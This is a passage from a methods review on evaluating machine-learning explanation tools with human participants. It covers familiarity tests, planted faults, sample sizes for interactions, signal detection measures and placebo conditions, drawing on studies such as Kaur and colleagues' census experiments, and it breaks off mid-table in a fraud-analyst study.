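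Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that practitioners often use explanation tools without fully understanding them, so the 2021 study began with a tutorial of about 40 minutes with comprehension questions. Seven of the ten practitioners struggled with the starting odds, and the group spent an average of a third of the tutorial on them. People who spent longer on the tutorial tended to answer questions about the model more accurately, including some with less machine learning experience. Training may make up for some missing experience. But the researchers observed only ten people and ran no statistical test, and careful people may both spend longer on tutorials and give better answers. Randomly assigning participants a long or short tutorial would show how much the training itself helps.

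Other research suggests that a technical background helps people read an explanation but doesn't stop them from trusting it too much. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people who had a technical background or had taken part in similar studies understood more accurately what explanations stated. *Sensible AI* (2022) cites evidence that experience with machine learning creates fixed expectations, which can lead people to rely on explanations too much or too little. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises an experiment in which even people who knew how AI systems work relied too much on a system's output and misread it.

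Findings about experience can also depend on how researchers ask about it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants saw charts about a model with or without an explanation written by a language model. The explanations raised trust more among people who used AI often, but less among people who had used explanation tools before. Researchers who measured "AI experience" with only one of these questions could have reached either conclusion, depending on which one they asked.

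### How rarely researchers test debugging knowledge

Very few studies from 2025 and 2026 test what participants know about debugging, and the closest ones are about help with ordinary programs. No published study of a model explanation tool seems to test participants on debugging trained models.

The most direct measurement of debugging familiarity comes from Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (*Beyond the Traceback*, 2026). They wrote 56 multiple-choice questions on reading code, interpreting error messages, locating faults and choosing repairs, then kept eight after a pilot. In the main study, 103 people took this test and then repaired a short Python program, with either Python's own error message or one of two styles of message rewritten by a language model. Participants rated the rewritten messages more favourably, but did not fix the program significantly more often or faster with them.

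Participants who scored six or more on the test went into the higher group, and those who scored three or less went into the lower group. Those who scored four or five went into the higher group only if they reported at least five years of Python experience, so self-report still affected some of the results. The lower group had 38 members split among three kinds of message, and about 13 for each is too few to show whether beginners benefit more than others. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the messages, and a stronger one might have given more useful hints.

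Two other studies measured expertise in programming, which is related to debugging but broader. In *Not All Scaffolds Are Equal* (2026), 120 people debugged programs, most of them with recordings of an expert's eye movements to guide them. Expertise correlated strongly with performance among people without the recordings (0.58), but not significantly among people who had them. This difference between the groups was itself significant (*p* = 0.004), which is good evidence that the recordings narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker programmers. *RTMS* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another form of debugging help.

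Classifying participants by self-reports can produce strange results. *XSearch* (2026) presents a code search tool that highlights which lines match each part of a query. The researchers formed ten pairs of people with similar academic level, years of programming and self-rated Python skill, and gave one member of each pair the highlighting. Highlighting raised accuracy from 69.5% to 80.0%, and the paper emphasizes a much larger gain among intermediate users, from 45% to 85%. But the published averages are consistent only if each group had a single intermediate user. Without highlighting, experts were also less accurate than novices (67% against 75%). Either the labels did not capture the skill the task required, or the groups were too small to support conclusions about experience.

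### A procedure for measuring familiarity

Participants' ratings of their own skill can be unreliable, as Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues found in a pilot for the debugging experiment in *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (2017). They chose five students who considered themselves advanced or expert C programmers. The students submitted only five patches in total in a working day, and said afterwards that they had overestimated their skill. In contrast, one professional in the main study fixed 27 bugs in 21.5 hours.

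A team could measure familiarity more reliably as follows:

1. Write a short knowledge test and try it on a pilot group. For a model explanation tool, include questions about models, such as what to check first when a classifier does well on test data and badly after release.
2. Give participants the test before they see the tool. Rank them by score, pair neighbours and toss a coin to decide which member of each pair gets the explanation.
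3. Give everyone a practice task with a pass mark, after a tutorial of the same length for both groups.
4. Write down in advance how the analysis will test whether the benefit depends on the score.

The pilot shows which questions to keep. A question that almost everyone answers correctly is useless, and so is one that strong and weak participants get right equally often. Moraru and colleagues checked for the second problem with a point-biserial correlation:

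$$r=\frac{M_1-M_0}{s}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

*M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>0</sub> are the average scores on the rest of the test for people who get the question right and wrong, *s* is the standard deviation of those scores, and *q* is the share who get it right. If half get it right, the averages are 10 and 7, and the standard deviation is 3, then *r* is 0.5, which means the question separates people well.

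Participants should pass a practice task only if they show that they understand the fault, since they could click on the right line by luck. *Context-Specific Instruction* (2025) counts a fault as located only if the participant names the exact faulty statement, in the right file and method, and gives a description consistent with it. Participants who fail should be able to try again. If a team removes them after assigning participants to groups, and the practice task is harder with the explanation, the explanation group will lose more of its weaker members and its results will look better than they should.

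For the planned analysis, researchers can use the scores directly instead of dividing people into novices and experts:

$$Y=\beta_0+\beta_1T+\beta_2K+\beta_3TK+\text{error}$$

*Y* is decision quality, *T* is 1 for people with the explanation and 0 for the others, and *K* is the test score minus the average. The benefit to a person with an average score is *β*<sub>1</sub>, and it changes by *β*<sub>3</sub> for each extra test point. If *β*<sub>1</sub> is 8 percentage points and *β*<sub>3</sub> is 2, someone two test points above average gains 12 percentage points and someone two below gains 4. A straight line would miss a benefit that peaks at middle scores, so a team that expects one should add a curved term to the analysis plan.

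### What it costs to find out who benefits

Suppose that half the participants are experienced, and half of each group get the explanation. The *main effect* is the average benefit of the explanation. The *interaction* is the difference between its benefit to experienced and to inexperienced people. With *N* participants whose scores have a standard deviation of *σ* within each group, the standard errors are

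$$SE_{\text{main}}=\sqrt{2\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt N}\qquad SE_{\text{interaction}}=\sqrt{4\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}}=\frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt N}$$

The interaction has twice the standard error of the main effect because it combines four averages, each from only a quarter of the participants. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect therefore takes four times the sample, and detecting an interaction half as large takes sixteen times. The statistician Andrew Gelman made this point in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) and explained it again in 2023 after readers remained confused.

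For example, suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 10 percentage points on average, and *σ* is 20 points. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, a team needs roughly these numbers:

| What the team wants to detect | Gain if experienced | Gain if inexperienced | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average gain of 10 points | – | – | 126 |
| An interaction of 10 points | 15 | 5 | 500 |
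| An interaction of 5 points | 12.5 | 7.5 | 2,000 |

With only 126 people, the chance of detecting the interaction would be about 29% in the second row and 11% in the third. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives medical researchers an example with the same ratios, in which the required sample grows from 664 to 2,656 to 10,624.

*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* explains that the required sample size also depends on the shape of the interaction. If an explanation helps beginners by 10 points and harms experts by 10, the interaction is 20 points and 126 people are enough to detect it, although the average benefit is zero. This could happen, since research on teaching has found that guidance that helps beginners can hinder people who know more.

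Many studies test each group separately to avoid recruiting the larger sample needed to test an interaction. The statistics blog Data Colada describes the common mistake of then inferring an interaction because the result is significant in one group and not in the other. Nam and colleagues found that their assistant significantly increased the number of subtasks completed by professionals (13 of the 16 were researchers) but not by students, and suggested that the benefit may depend on background. Their statistical model estimated a benefit of 0.57 for professionals, with a standard error of 0.22, and 0.29 for students, with a standard error of 0.25. The difference is 0.28, with a standard error of about 0.33, so the data are consistent with equal benefits. Nam and colleagues had decided against testing the interaction because they had too few participants.

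If every participant works both with and without the explanation, on different tasks, the study needs fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison. The fourfold and sixteenfold ratios stay the same. A team that can't recruit hundreds of people would often do better to study only the group that will use the tool and leave open whether others would benefit.

### When students can stand in for professionals

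Professional developers are expensive to recruit and hard to keep in a study. Böhme and colleagues contacted more than 2,000 developers directly, advertised on freelance sites and invited 89 people. Only 12 completed the experiment, which took two to three working days and paid $540. People who finish such a long experiment may be unusually skilled or determined, so a sample of professionals can also be unrepresentative.

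Students are a reasonable choice for finding faults in a display. If several of them think dark green means "correct", some professionals probably will too. Students can also help a team choose between two displays of the same explanation, provided the better choice doesn't depend on experience. They are less suitable for estimating how much time a tool would save at work, because that depends on how fast its users already are.

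Test scores are a better basis than job titles for deciding whether students can stand in for developers. A student who scores as well as the intended users is a plausible substitute if the tool's benefit depends mainly on what the test measures. But a short test cannot cover what a developer has learned from years of working with one system, such as which modules break after an update. If a tool works by prompting people to use that kind of knowledge, testing it with students will make it look less useful than it is.

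A team that relies on students can ask a few professionals to try the same tasks without the explanation. This can reveal that the tasks are unsuitable, though a few people are not enough to show that both groups would benefit equally. If the professionals solve nearly all the tasks unaided, the explanation can do little to improve their decisions, even if it helps the students a lot.

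## Setting tasks with known faults

To score a developer's judgment of a model, researchers need to know what is wrong with the model. They seldom know this about real models, so many studies plant a fault and see whether practitioners find it. The scores mean little if participants could spot the fault without the explanation, or if the explanation doesn't reveal it. Much of the work is therefore checking for both problems before anyone takes part.

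### Building a task with a right answer

The faults should be ones that practitioners meet at work. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in building and evaluating models. One problem was missing values. People often fill the gaps in a column with its average, which misleads a model if the gaps are more common in one class than another. Kaur and colleagues reproduced this problem in 1994 census records, which their models used to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age. The models then predicted high incomes unusually often for 38-year-olds.

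The researchers acknowledge that six interviews are too few for a complete list of faults, but the interviews make it harder to pick only faults that the tool shows well.

A planted fault may barely change a model's predictions, so researchers should measure its effect. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) does this in a test where a language model, instead of a person, looks for faults in models that predict patients' outcomes. For each fault, the paper reports the share of patients whose predictions changed and the average size of the change. Reversing the effect of age changed the predictions for 96% of patients, and the auditor found this fault in all three runs. In another model, reversing the effect of a visuospatial disorder changed 18% of predictions by about half as much, and the auditor missed it every time. An audit script did find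 this fault, which rules out the possibility that it was too faint to detect.

It also helps to check that the planted fault is the only thing wrong. *BuggyMLE* (2026), which plants bugs in machine-learning engineering tasks, compares scores on the clean tasks with "oracle" scores. The two are almost identical, and researchers should want the same result when they undo their own planted faults.

The explanation must then differ between models with and without the fault, and the earlier tests with hospital tags showed that it may not. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs to recordings so that a model would use them to judge a speaker's emotion. The explanation method located the coughs well, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it also gave a cough some importance in a model trained on the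 original recordings. This may be a general problem, since *Feature salience* (2026) concludes that explanations depend more on how conspicuous a feature is than on how much information it carries about the task.

If every model in a study has a fault, a participant who rejects them all gets a perfect score. Participants should therefore judge some sound models alongside the faulty ones.

Finally, researchers should decide what counts as finding a fault before they see any answers. Suppose a participant writes that the spike at age 38 looks odd. Kaur and colleagues would give this full credit, because they accepted any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish for more tests. A stricter study might also require participants to identify the cause or suggest a workable repair. Either rule is defensible, but choosing between them afterwards would let researchers pick the one that makes their tool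 look better. The clinical audit had a sealed, time-stamped answer key, which makes later changes easy to notice.

### What data scientists missed in the charts

For their first study, Kaur and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a notebook containing the census data, a trained model and an explanation tool. Six used a generalized additive model (GAM). A GAM predicts by adding up a separate curve for each column, so it can show exactly how age affects the result. The other five used SHAP charts of a model built from many decision trees. Everyone received a printed tutorial and then answered questions, six of which concerned the issues from the interviews.

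| Issue | How it appeared in the task | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | The age of some high earners became 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were separate employers | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant columns | Education appeared both as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours fell into four crude bands | 3 of 11 |
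| Outdated data | Participants had to say whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | Participants had to suggest improvements from explanations of 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

The paper reports that participants found an average of 2.5 issues each, although the counts in the table come to 2.6. Even this low average overstates how much the tools helped. The two issues that most people found hardly required the charts, because anyone can doubt that data from 1994 still applies. Participants found the other four in only 11 of 44 attempts, although the scoring was lenient and the questions pointed them to the affected columns. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

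Some participants saw the evidence and rationalized it. One noticed the effect of being 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart accurately showed how the model treated 38-year-olds, but the participant took it for a fact about incomes.

The study had no group without charts, so it doesn't show whether the tools helped or hurt. Four of the 11 people noticed the age problem, and fewer might have noticed it in the raw data.

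A survey of 197 people with machine learning experience then used the same data, models and tools to test how much the content of an explanation matters. About half of the respondents saw the normal charts. For the others, the researchers rearranged the column names so that the least important columns appeared most important, and vice versa. They preregistered their main comparisons, publishing the plan before analysing the data.

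| Outcome | Effect of rearranging the names | Difference between tools |
|---|---|---|
| Reading values from the charts | None | GAM users were more accurate |
| Confidence in understanding the charts | None | Higher with GAM |
| Workload | None | Lower with GAM |
| Confidence that the explanations were reasonable | None | None |
| Confidence that the model was reasonable | Lower | With rearranged names, lower with GAM than with SHAP |
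| Readiness to deploy the model | None | None |
| Voiced suspicion of the data, model or tool | None | None |

"None" here means no statistically significant difference. The first row is unsurprising because the questions were about what the chart showed, and a nonsensical chart can be as easy to read as a sensible one. The results for the model are more troubling. People who saw the rearranged charts had less confidence in the model, so they had noticed something, but they were no less willing to deploy it and seldom said what bothered them.

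About two thirds of all respondents gave the model a favourable deployment rating, even though its training data contained the planted faults. They weren't necessarily all careless, because the survey didn't specify the consequences of a bad deployment. One respondent wrote, "I would deploy it and see if it works," which might be reasonable for a small trial that can easily be reversed. If the task stated the consequences, it would be clearer who had made a mistake.

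GAM users seem to have understood their charts better and been more sceptical of the nonsensical ones. But the two tools explained different models and drew different charts, so the result doesn't show that Shapley values themselves are harder to understand.

In an analysis they had not preregistered, Kaur and colleagues also found that more experienced people read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. More experienced people also had less confidence in the explanations (correlation −0.17) and in the model (−0.27). The paper calls this relationship "strong", but experience accounts for only about 3% and 7% of the variation in confidence. One respondent with two months of experience worried about the spike in age, while another with four years, looking at rearranged charts, saw no red flags. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) also reports an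 inverse relationship between comprehension and trust, in visual explanations of biased models.

### Quick answers and good-enough answers

Four years later, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added the missing control group in a preregistered experiment with 119 practitioners, reported in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They used the same census data, with the age fault and the redundant education columns, and randomly assigned people to one of five groups. Two groups had GAM or SHAP charts, and two had interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool. The control group had an ordinary notebook with a model but no ready-made explanations.

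Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model, such as which column to remove or why the model had misclassified someone.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time (minutes) | Effort (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 59% | 19.7 | 4.2 |
| GAM charts | 44% | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 42% | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard | 41% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
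| What-If Tool | 42% | 4.6 | 4.7 |

People using any of the four tools were significantly less accurate than the control group. Kaur and colleagues attribute this to *bounded rationality*, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. People can get such an answer from a clear chart almost at once. The researchers had hoped that interactive tools would encourage more careful thinking, but these mostly added effort.

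The tool users' accuracy is even worse than it looks, because two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would score 40%. Kaur and colleagues wrote some of the wrong options to match a hasty reading of a chart or a common assumption about income, and they emphasise how often people chose these plausible answers. But tool users chose them 43% of the time, close to the 40% that guessing would produce. Many participants may have paid little attention. If inattentive people were more likely to abandon the harder control task, their leaving would have inflated the control group's score. The researchers added hints to the control task to prevent dropouts.

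Those hints complicate the comparison. For a question about one person's prediction, the hint gave the control group the same kind of chart that the other groups saw automatically. The control group also had code for ranking the columns by importance. The experiment therefore compares explanations shown automatically with explanations that people have to fetch or produce. Hints alone are unlikely to explain the control group's lead, because people with the interactive tools opened just as many and still did badly. More likely, running code and reading documentation made the control group think about what they were looking at.

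Experience did not predict how much time or effort people spent, though people who had used explanation tools for longer were slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer that a glance at the chart suggested. People who suspected errors in the data answered more accurately (a correlation of 0.30), and those who were confident in their answers did worse (−0.25). A tool that makes developers more confident may therefore do harm.

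### Faults that are visible without the explanation

Adebayo and colleagues, whose tests of heatmaps on faulty image models appear above, also ran a user study in 2020. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, and over 80% reported some experience with machine learning. Participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells models that recognise dog breeds. They saw pictures of dogs with the model's labels and heatmaps, rated how ready the model was for sale from 1 to 5, and gave a reason.

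Participants assessed one sound model and three faulty ones: one trained on random labels, one with random values in its top layer, and one tested on dog breeds missing from its training data. They rejected the faulty models, but mainly because the predicted labels were wrong. They were right to rely on the labels, since someone who sees a model call a beagle a pug doesn't need a heatmap to reject it. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether heatmaps could expose these faults.

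The remaining model had learned to recognise each breed by its background, such as a canyon for beagles. Participants saw it label pictures with those backgrounds, where it would usually be right, so the heatmaps were the main clue to the fault. The average ratings depended heavily on the heatmap method.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
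| Relies on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

Gradient heatmaps show how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the picture. With either method, participants rated the sound model clearly higher than the faulty model. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the faulty model slightly higher. A study without the sound model would have missed this failure, because a rating of about 3 for a faulty model could just mean that participants were cautious.

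Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that their classifier for birds and dogs relied on backgrounds by testing it on empty scenes. They did not repeat this check on the dog-breed model in the user study, so a weak fault in that model could explain the participants' uncertainty.

Explanations add the most when a fault leaves a model's predictions correct, and people seldom look for such faults. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, asked 18 machine learning practitioners to investigate a bird recognition model built by a fictional intern and decide whether it was ready to deploy. The model covered ten species, and the training pictures of one woodpecker all contained a cactus. The model could misclassify this bird in test pictures without a cactus, which was visible in its error rates, but it could also classify the bird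 correctly by relying on the cactus.

Participants had an hour with an interface that combined heatmaps, written lists of visual features and a search function. Balayn and colleagues gave one point for each fault matched with a relevant repair, and half a point for each well-described fault without one. Participants found 3.5 faults on average, with a maximum of seven. But they concentrated on visible errors, and until the researchers prompted them, they generally didn't consider that a correct prediction might rest on a bad cue.

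The average is hard to interpret without a control group, especially because the researchers steered the later part of each session towards four particular failures. The published charts also omit three experienced practitioners who found fewer than two faults. Balayn and colleagues explain that they did not want to debug by examining what the model had learned. That would justify analysing them separately, but a team adopting the tool would also include people like them.

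### An answer key that resembles the tool

Researchers can avoid planting faults by using errors that a model makes naturally, but then someone has to work out what caused them. In *DeepSeer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) used natural errors from recurrent neural networks, an older type of model that reads text one word at a time. Their tool groups the network's internal states into a diagram and shows how the prediction changes after each word. They had 14 graduate students use DeepSeer and another 14 use LIME to explain why the network had misclassified five sentences.

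| Average per participant | DeepSeer | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable explanations, out of five | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Words correctly blamed for an error | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Words wrongly blamed | 0.9 | 3.5 |

These differences are large and statistically significant. The last row is particularly useful because both groups blamed nearly the same number of words (5.8 with DeepSeer and 5.6 with LIME), but 84% of the DeepSeer group's choices were right, compared with only 38% of the LIME group's. A study that counted the blamed words without checking them would have found the tools equally productive.

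The answer key may have favoured DeepSeer, though. Two of the researchers identified the causes by inspecting the network's hidden states and the training data, and DeepSeer shows its users those states. LIME users could browse the same data but not the hidden states; they saw only which words mattered in a simplified copy of the model. The researchers could have built a more neutral key by deleting or replacing each suspected word and checking whether the network then classified the sentence correctly.

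Newer studies have not settled these problems. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked the concepts that image classifiers should not rely on, but the study had only six sessions. The 2026 clinical audit has a much better answer key, but it tested how well a language model finds faults, not what a person would notice in a chart.

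### Why false alarms have to count

Suppose developers reject 50% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones without an explanation tool. With the tool, they reject 80% of the faulty models but also 40% of the sound ones. A study that included only faulty models would show an improvement of 30 percentage points.

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell faulty from sound models from how willing they are to reject a model at all. It uses the hit rate *H*, the share of faulty models they reject, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of sound models they reject. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas:

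$$d'=z(H)-z(F)\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(H)+z(F)\bigr]$$

The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −1.28. A higher *d*′ (pronounced "d-prime") means better discrimination. A positive *c* means people are reluctant to reject a model, and a negative *c* means they reject models readily.

| | *H* | *F* | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
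| Without the tool | 50% | 10% | 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28 | 0.64 |
| With the tool | 80% | 40% | 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09 | −0.29 |

With the tool, developers are slightly worse at telling faulty models from sound ones. They catch more faults only because they reject more models of both kinds. If they had become stricter without getting worse at telling the two apart, they could have caught 80% of the faulty models while wrongly rejecting about 33% of the sound ones instead of 40%.

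Lower discrimination doesn't always mean worse decisions, because the penalty for each kind of error matters too. In the earlier example, 30 of every 100 builds are defective, and the penalty is 5 points for accepting a defective build and 1 for rejecting a sound one. The tool would reduce the total penalty from 82 to 58, but telling developers to be stricter would reduce it to about 53 without any tool.

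A study needs many judgements to measure *d*′ precisely. If each group judged 100 faulty and 100 sound models, the difference in *d*′ would have a standard error of about 0.29, even if the judgements were independent. The drop of 0.19 could easily be due to chance, while the shift in *c* would be clear. The formula also assumes that the evidence for faulty and for sound models follows normal curves of equal width. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025), which is about explanations in recommender systems, uses an alternative measure that doesn't depend on normal curves.

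The same calculation works for a developer who receives advice from a model. When the person initially disagreed with the advice, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting it as a hit if it was correct and as a false alarm if it was incorrect.

Of the studies above in which people looked for planted faults, only Adebayo and colleagues' included a model without faults. Balayn and colleagues describe participants who blamed the wrong feature after seeing a few pictures, but their scoring system has no penalty for this mistake. A developer who made it at work might spend a week collecting new pictures and retraining the model for nothing.

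### Whether the results carry over to real work

People who know that a study is about faults will look for them. Balayn and colleagues' results suggest that this effect is large, since a single prompt made participants consider faults they had overlooked. Such studies therefore probably overestimate how often people detect faults in everyday work. The difference in detection rates between people with and without an explanation is safer to generalise, because both groups are equally alert. Even that comparison can mislead if explanations help mainly by making unsuspecting people suspicious, because study participants are suspicious already. Researchers can reduce the problem by first asking a neutral question, such as whether the model is ready to release, and mentioning possible faults only after recording the answer.

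Another objection is that planted faults are too easy to find, since real data seldom has a cactus in every picture of one species and real faults often overlap. But they aren't always easy, as the 11 data scientists showed. Researchers can also adjust the difficulty, for example by putting the cactus in all, three quarters or half of the training pictures to find the proportion at which people stop noticing it. Including a few faults that a team found and fixed in its own models would also help. Like the real software bugs that Xia and colleagues used, these are natural faults with a known repair.

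An hour may also be too short to learn a complicated tool. Some of Balayn and colleagues' participants felt overwhelmed at first, and several who were struggling began to find faults after hearing how others had used the explanations. Researchers who run a single session could therefore underrate a tool that takes practice. But lack of time doesn't explain every poor result. In the 2024 experiment, tool users chose to stop after less than five minutes on average, while the control group spent almost twenty minutes on the questions. To learn whether practice helps, researchers would have to test the same people again after several weeks of ordinary use. They would need new faults, because participants would remember to check age 38.

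## Comparing decisions made with and without the explanation

When a task has known answers, researchers can measure how much explanations improve decisions by randomly assigning which participants see them or which cases include them. They then have to choose what the other group sees instead.

### What each comparison shows

Suppose a model predicts whether a code change contains a bug, and a tool highlights the lines that led to the prediction. Researchers randomly assign developers to four conditions and get these hypothetical results.

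| Condition | What developers see | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No model | The code change | 70% |
| Prediction only | The change and the prediction | 78% |
| Placebo explanation | The same, with lines highlighted at random | 79% |
| Real explanation | The same, with the lines the tool selected | 80% |

Each pair of conditions answers a different question.

| Comparison | Difference | Question |
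|---|---|---|
| Prediction only and no model | 8 points | Does the prediction help? |
| Real explanation and prediction only | 2 points | Does adding the explanation help? |
| Real explanation and placebo | 1 point | Does it matter which lines are highlighted? |
| Real explanation and no model | 10 points | Does the whole tool help? |

If the researchers had tested only the first and last groups, they would have found a gain of 10 points and might have credited it to the highlighting, although the prediction alone accounts for 8. Published studies have had this problem. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) points to a 2018 experiment by Lundberg and others, in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low oxygen levels during surgery. They did better with a system that showed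 a risk score and a SHAP explanation than without it. None of them saw the score alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether the explanation helped.

A study needs a placebo explanation, such as random highlighting, because any explanation may change how people treat a prediction, as random heatmaps did in Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews. It still needs a prediction-only condition, because if random highlighting distracts people, a useless explanation will seem helpful by comparison.

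*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) used all four conditions in a randomised trial with 1,058 online workers, who guessed people's ages from photographs. The real explanation was a heatmap from the model that made the prediction. A "spurious" heatmap came from a second model trained to rely partly on the background, and a random one highlighted areas near the edge of the picture.

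| Condition | Average error (years) |
|---|---|
| No model | 10.0 |
| Prediction only | 8.4 |
| Prediction with real heatmap | 8.0 |
| Prediction with spurious heatmap | 8.5 |
| Prediction with random heatmap | 8.7 |

Showing the prediction with the real heatmap reduced participants' error by two years compared with no model, but showing the prediction alone reduced it by 1.6 years. None of the differences between the last four rows is statistically significant. Introducing the model as a fallible teammate called Pat, without a heatmap, also brought the error down to 8.0. Participants rated even the random heatmaps 4.7 out of 7 for being understandable and reasonable, compared with 5.4 for the real ones. One participant wrote that the model "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but accepted its guesses because the ages sounded right.

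Chu and colleagues planned to collect enough guesses to detect a difference of one year. They could easily have missed a true benefit of 0.4 years, so the trial is stronger evidence against a large effect of the heatmaps than against a small one.

### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% correct, at the usual 5% significance level. If every participant makes one decision, the number needed in each group is

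$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}=\frac{7.85\times(0.21+0.16)}{0.01}\approx 290$$

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

Few teams can recruit 580 developers, but each developer can make several decisions. Twenty decisions by one person are worth less than twenty by different people, because someone who gets one right is more likely to get the next one right too. If the correlation between two decisions by the same person is *ρ* and everyone makes *m* decisions, the number of people needed in each group becomes

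$$n_{\text{people}}=290\times\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}$$

With 20 decisions each and a correlation of 0.1, this is 290 × 2.9 / 20, or about 42 people.

| Decisions per person | People per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 290 |
| 5 | 81 |
| 20 | 42 |
| 100 | 32 |

The study needs at least 29 participants, however many decisions each person makes. Beyond about 20 decisions per person, recruiting a few more people usually helps more than asking the current participants for more decisions, which tires them.

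These figures are for a gain of 10 percentage points, which might be realistic for a whole tool, but the explanation alone is likely to contribute less. Detecting a rise from 75% with only the prediction to 80% with the explanation added would take about 1,090 people per group if each made one decision, or about 158 if each made 20. Many studies with 10 or 20 people per group could not have detected an effect of this size, so their null results are weak evidence about whether one exists.

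The calculation also treats the cases as interchangeable. If everyone reviews the same 20 functions, the result may depend on those functions, and recruiting more developers won't fix that. Using a larger pool of functions and giving each developer a different selection helps.

### Comparing people with themselves

The calculation above is for a *between-person* design, in which each participant works in only one condition. In a *within-person* design, everyone works in all conditions, on different cases, and each person's results are compared with their own. If each developer made 10 decisions with the explanation and 10 without, about 26 developers would be enough to detect the rise from 70% to 80%, compared with 84 in the two groups of 42. This assumes that the explanation helps everyone by about the same amount.

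In a within-person design, people carry what they learn from one condition into the next. A developer who sees from a heatmap that a bird classifier relies on a cactus will still know this when she works without the heatmap. Her unaided decisions improve, so the explanation appears to help less than it did. Randomising the order spreads the effects of practice and fatigue across the conditions, but it doesn't remove this carry-over. Within-person designs therefore suit explanations of single cases, such as the reasons for one bug prediction, while explanations that reveal something lasting about a model need to be tested with separate groups.

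In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) took several precautions in a within-person study of 85 doctors and medical students reading chest X-rays. Each participant saw 20 cases in each of four conditions, in random order, with three-minute breaks in between. The researchers also told participants that each condition used a different AI model, so that their opinion of one would not affect their opinion of the next, although the same classifier made all the predictions.

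*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation within a single decision by revealing them in stages. This requires less data, since each case serves as its own comparison. But participants who answer again have had longer to think, which could also change their answers, so a placebo explanation at the last stage would be a useful check.

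### Fraud analysts and the cost of their mistakes

Amarasinghe and colleagues ran one of the most realistic comparisons. Their participants were fraud analysts rather than developers, but they were doing their normal job with explanation methods that developers also use. An online retailer uses a model to score each purchase for fraud risk. The system automatically approves low-risk purchases and rejects high-risk ones, and analysts review the rest. All three analysts available for this work took part, and they could approve a purchase, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

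The researchers randomly divided past purchases among seven conditions, with 500 in each. Analysts saw the purchase data alone, the data with the model's score, or the data with the score and an explanation listing six features. The explanations came from TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for decision trees), LIME or TreeInterpreter. Two other conditions used placebo explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

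Counting right decisions would have been misleading here. Only 15% of the reviewed purchases were fraudulent, so an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead estimated the money lost through wrong decisions as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would bring. They assumed that approving a fraudulent purchase costs three times its value. Blocking a legitimate one costs 0.8 times its value: a 50% chance of losing the sale, plus a 10% chance of losing future purchases worth three times as much. With *v* as the value of a purchase, the measure is

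$$\text{Percent dollar regret}=100\times\frac{\sum_{\text{blocked legitimate}}0.8\,v+\sum_{\text{approved fraud}}3\,v}{\sum_{\text{all legitimate}}4\,v}$$

The 4 in the denominator stands for the sale and the future purchases. Escalated purchases count as correct but add ten minutes to the decision time.

| Condition | Regret (%) | Time (seconds) | Accuracy (%) | Escalated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
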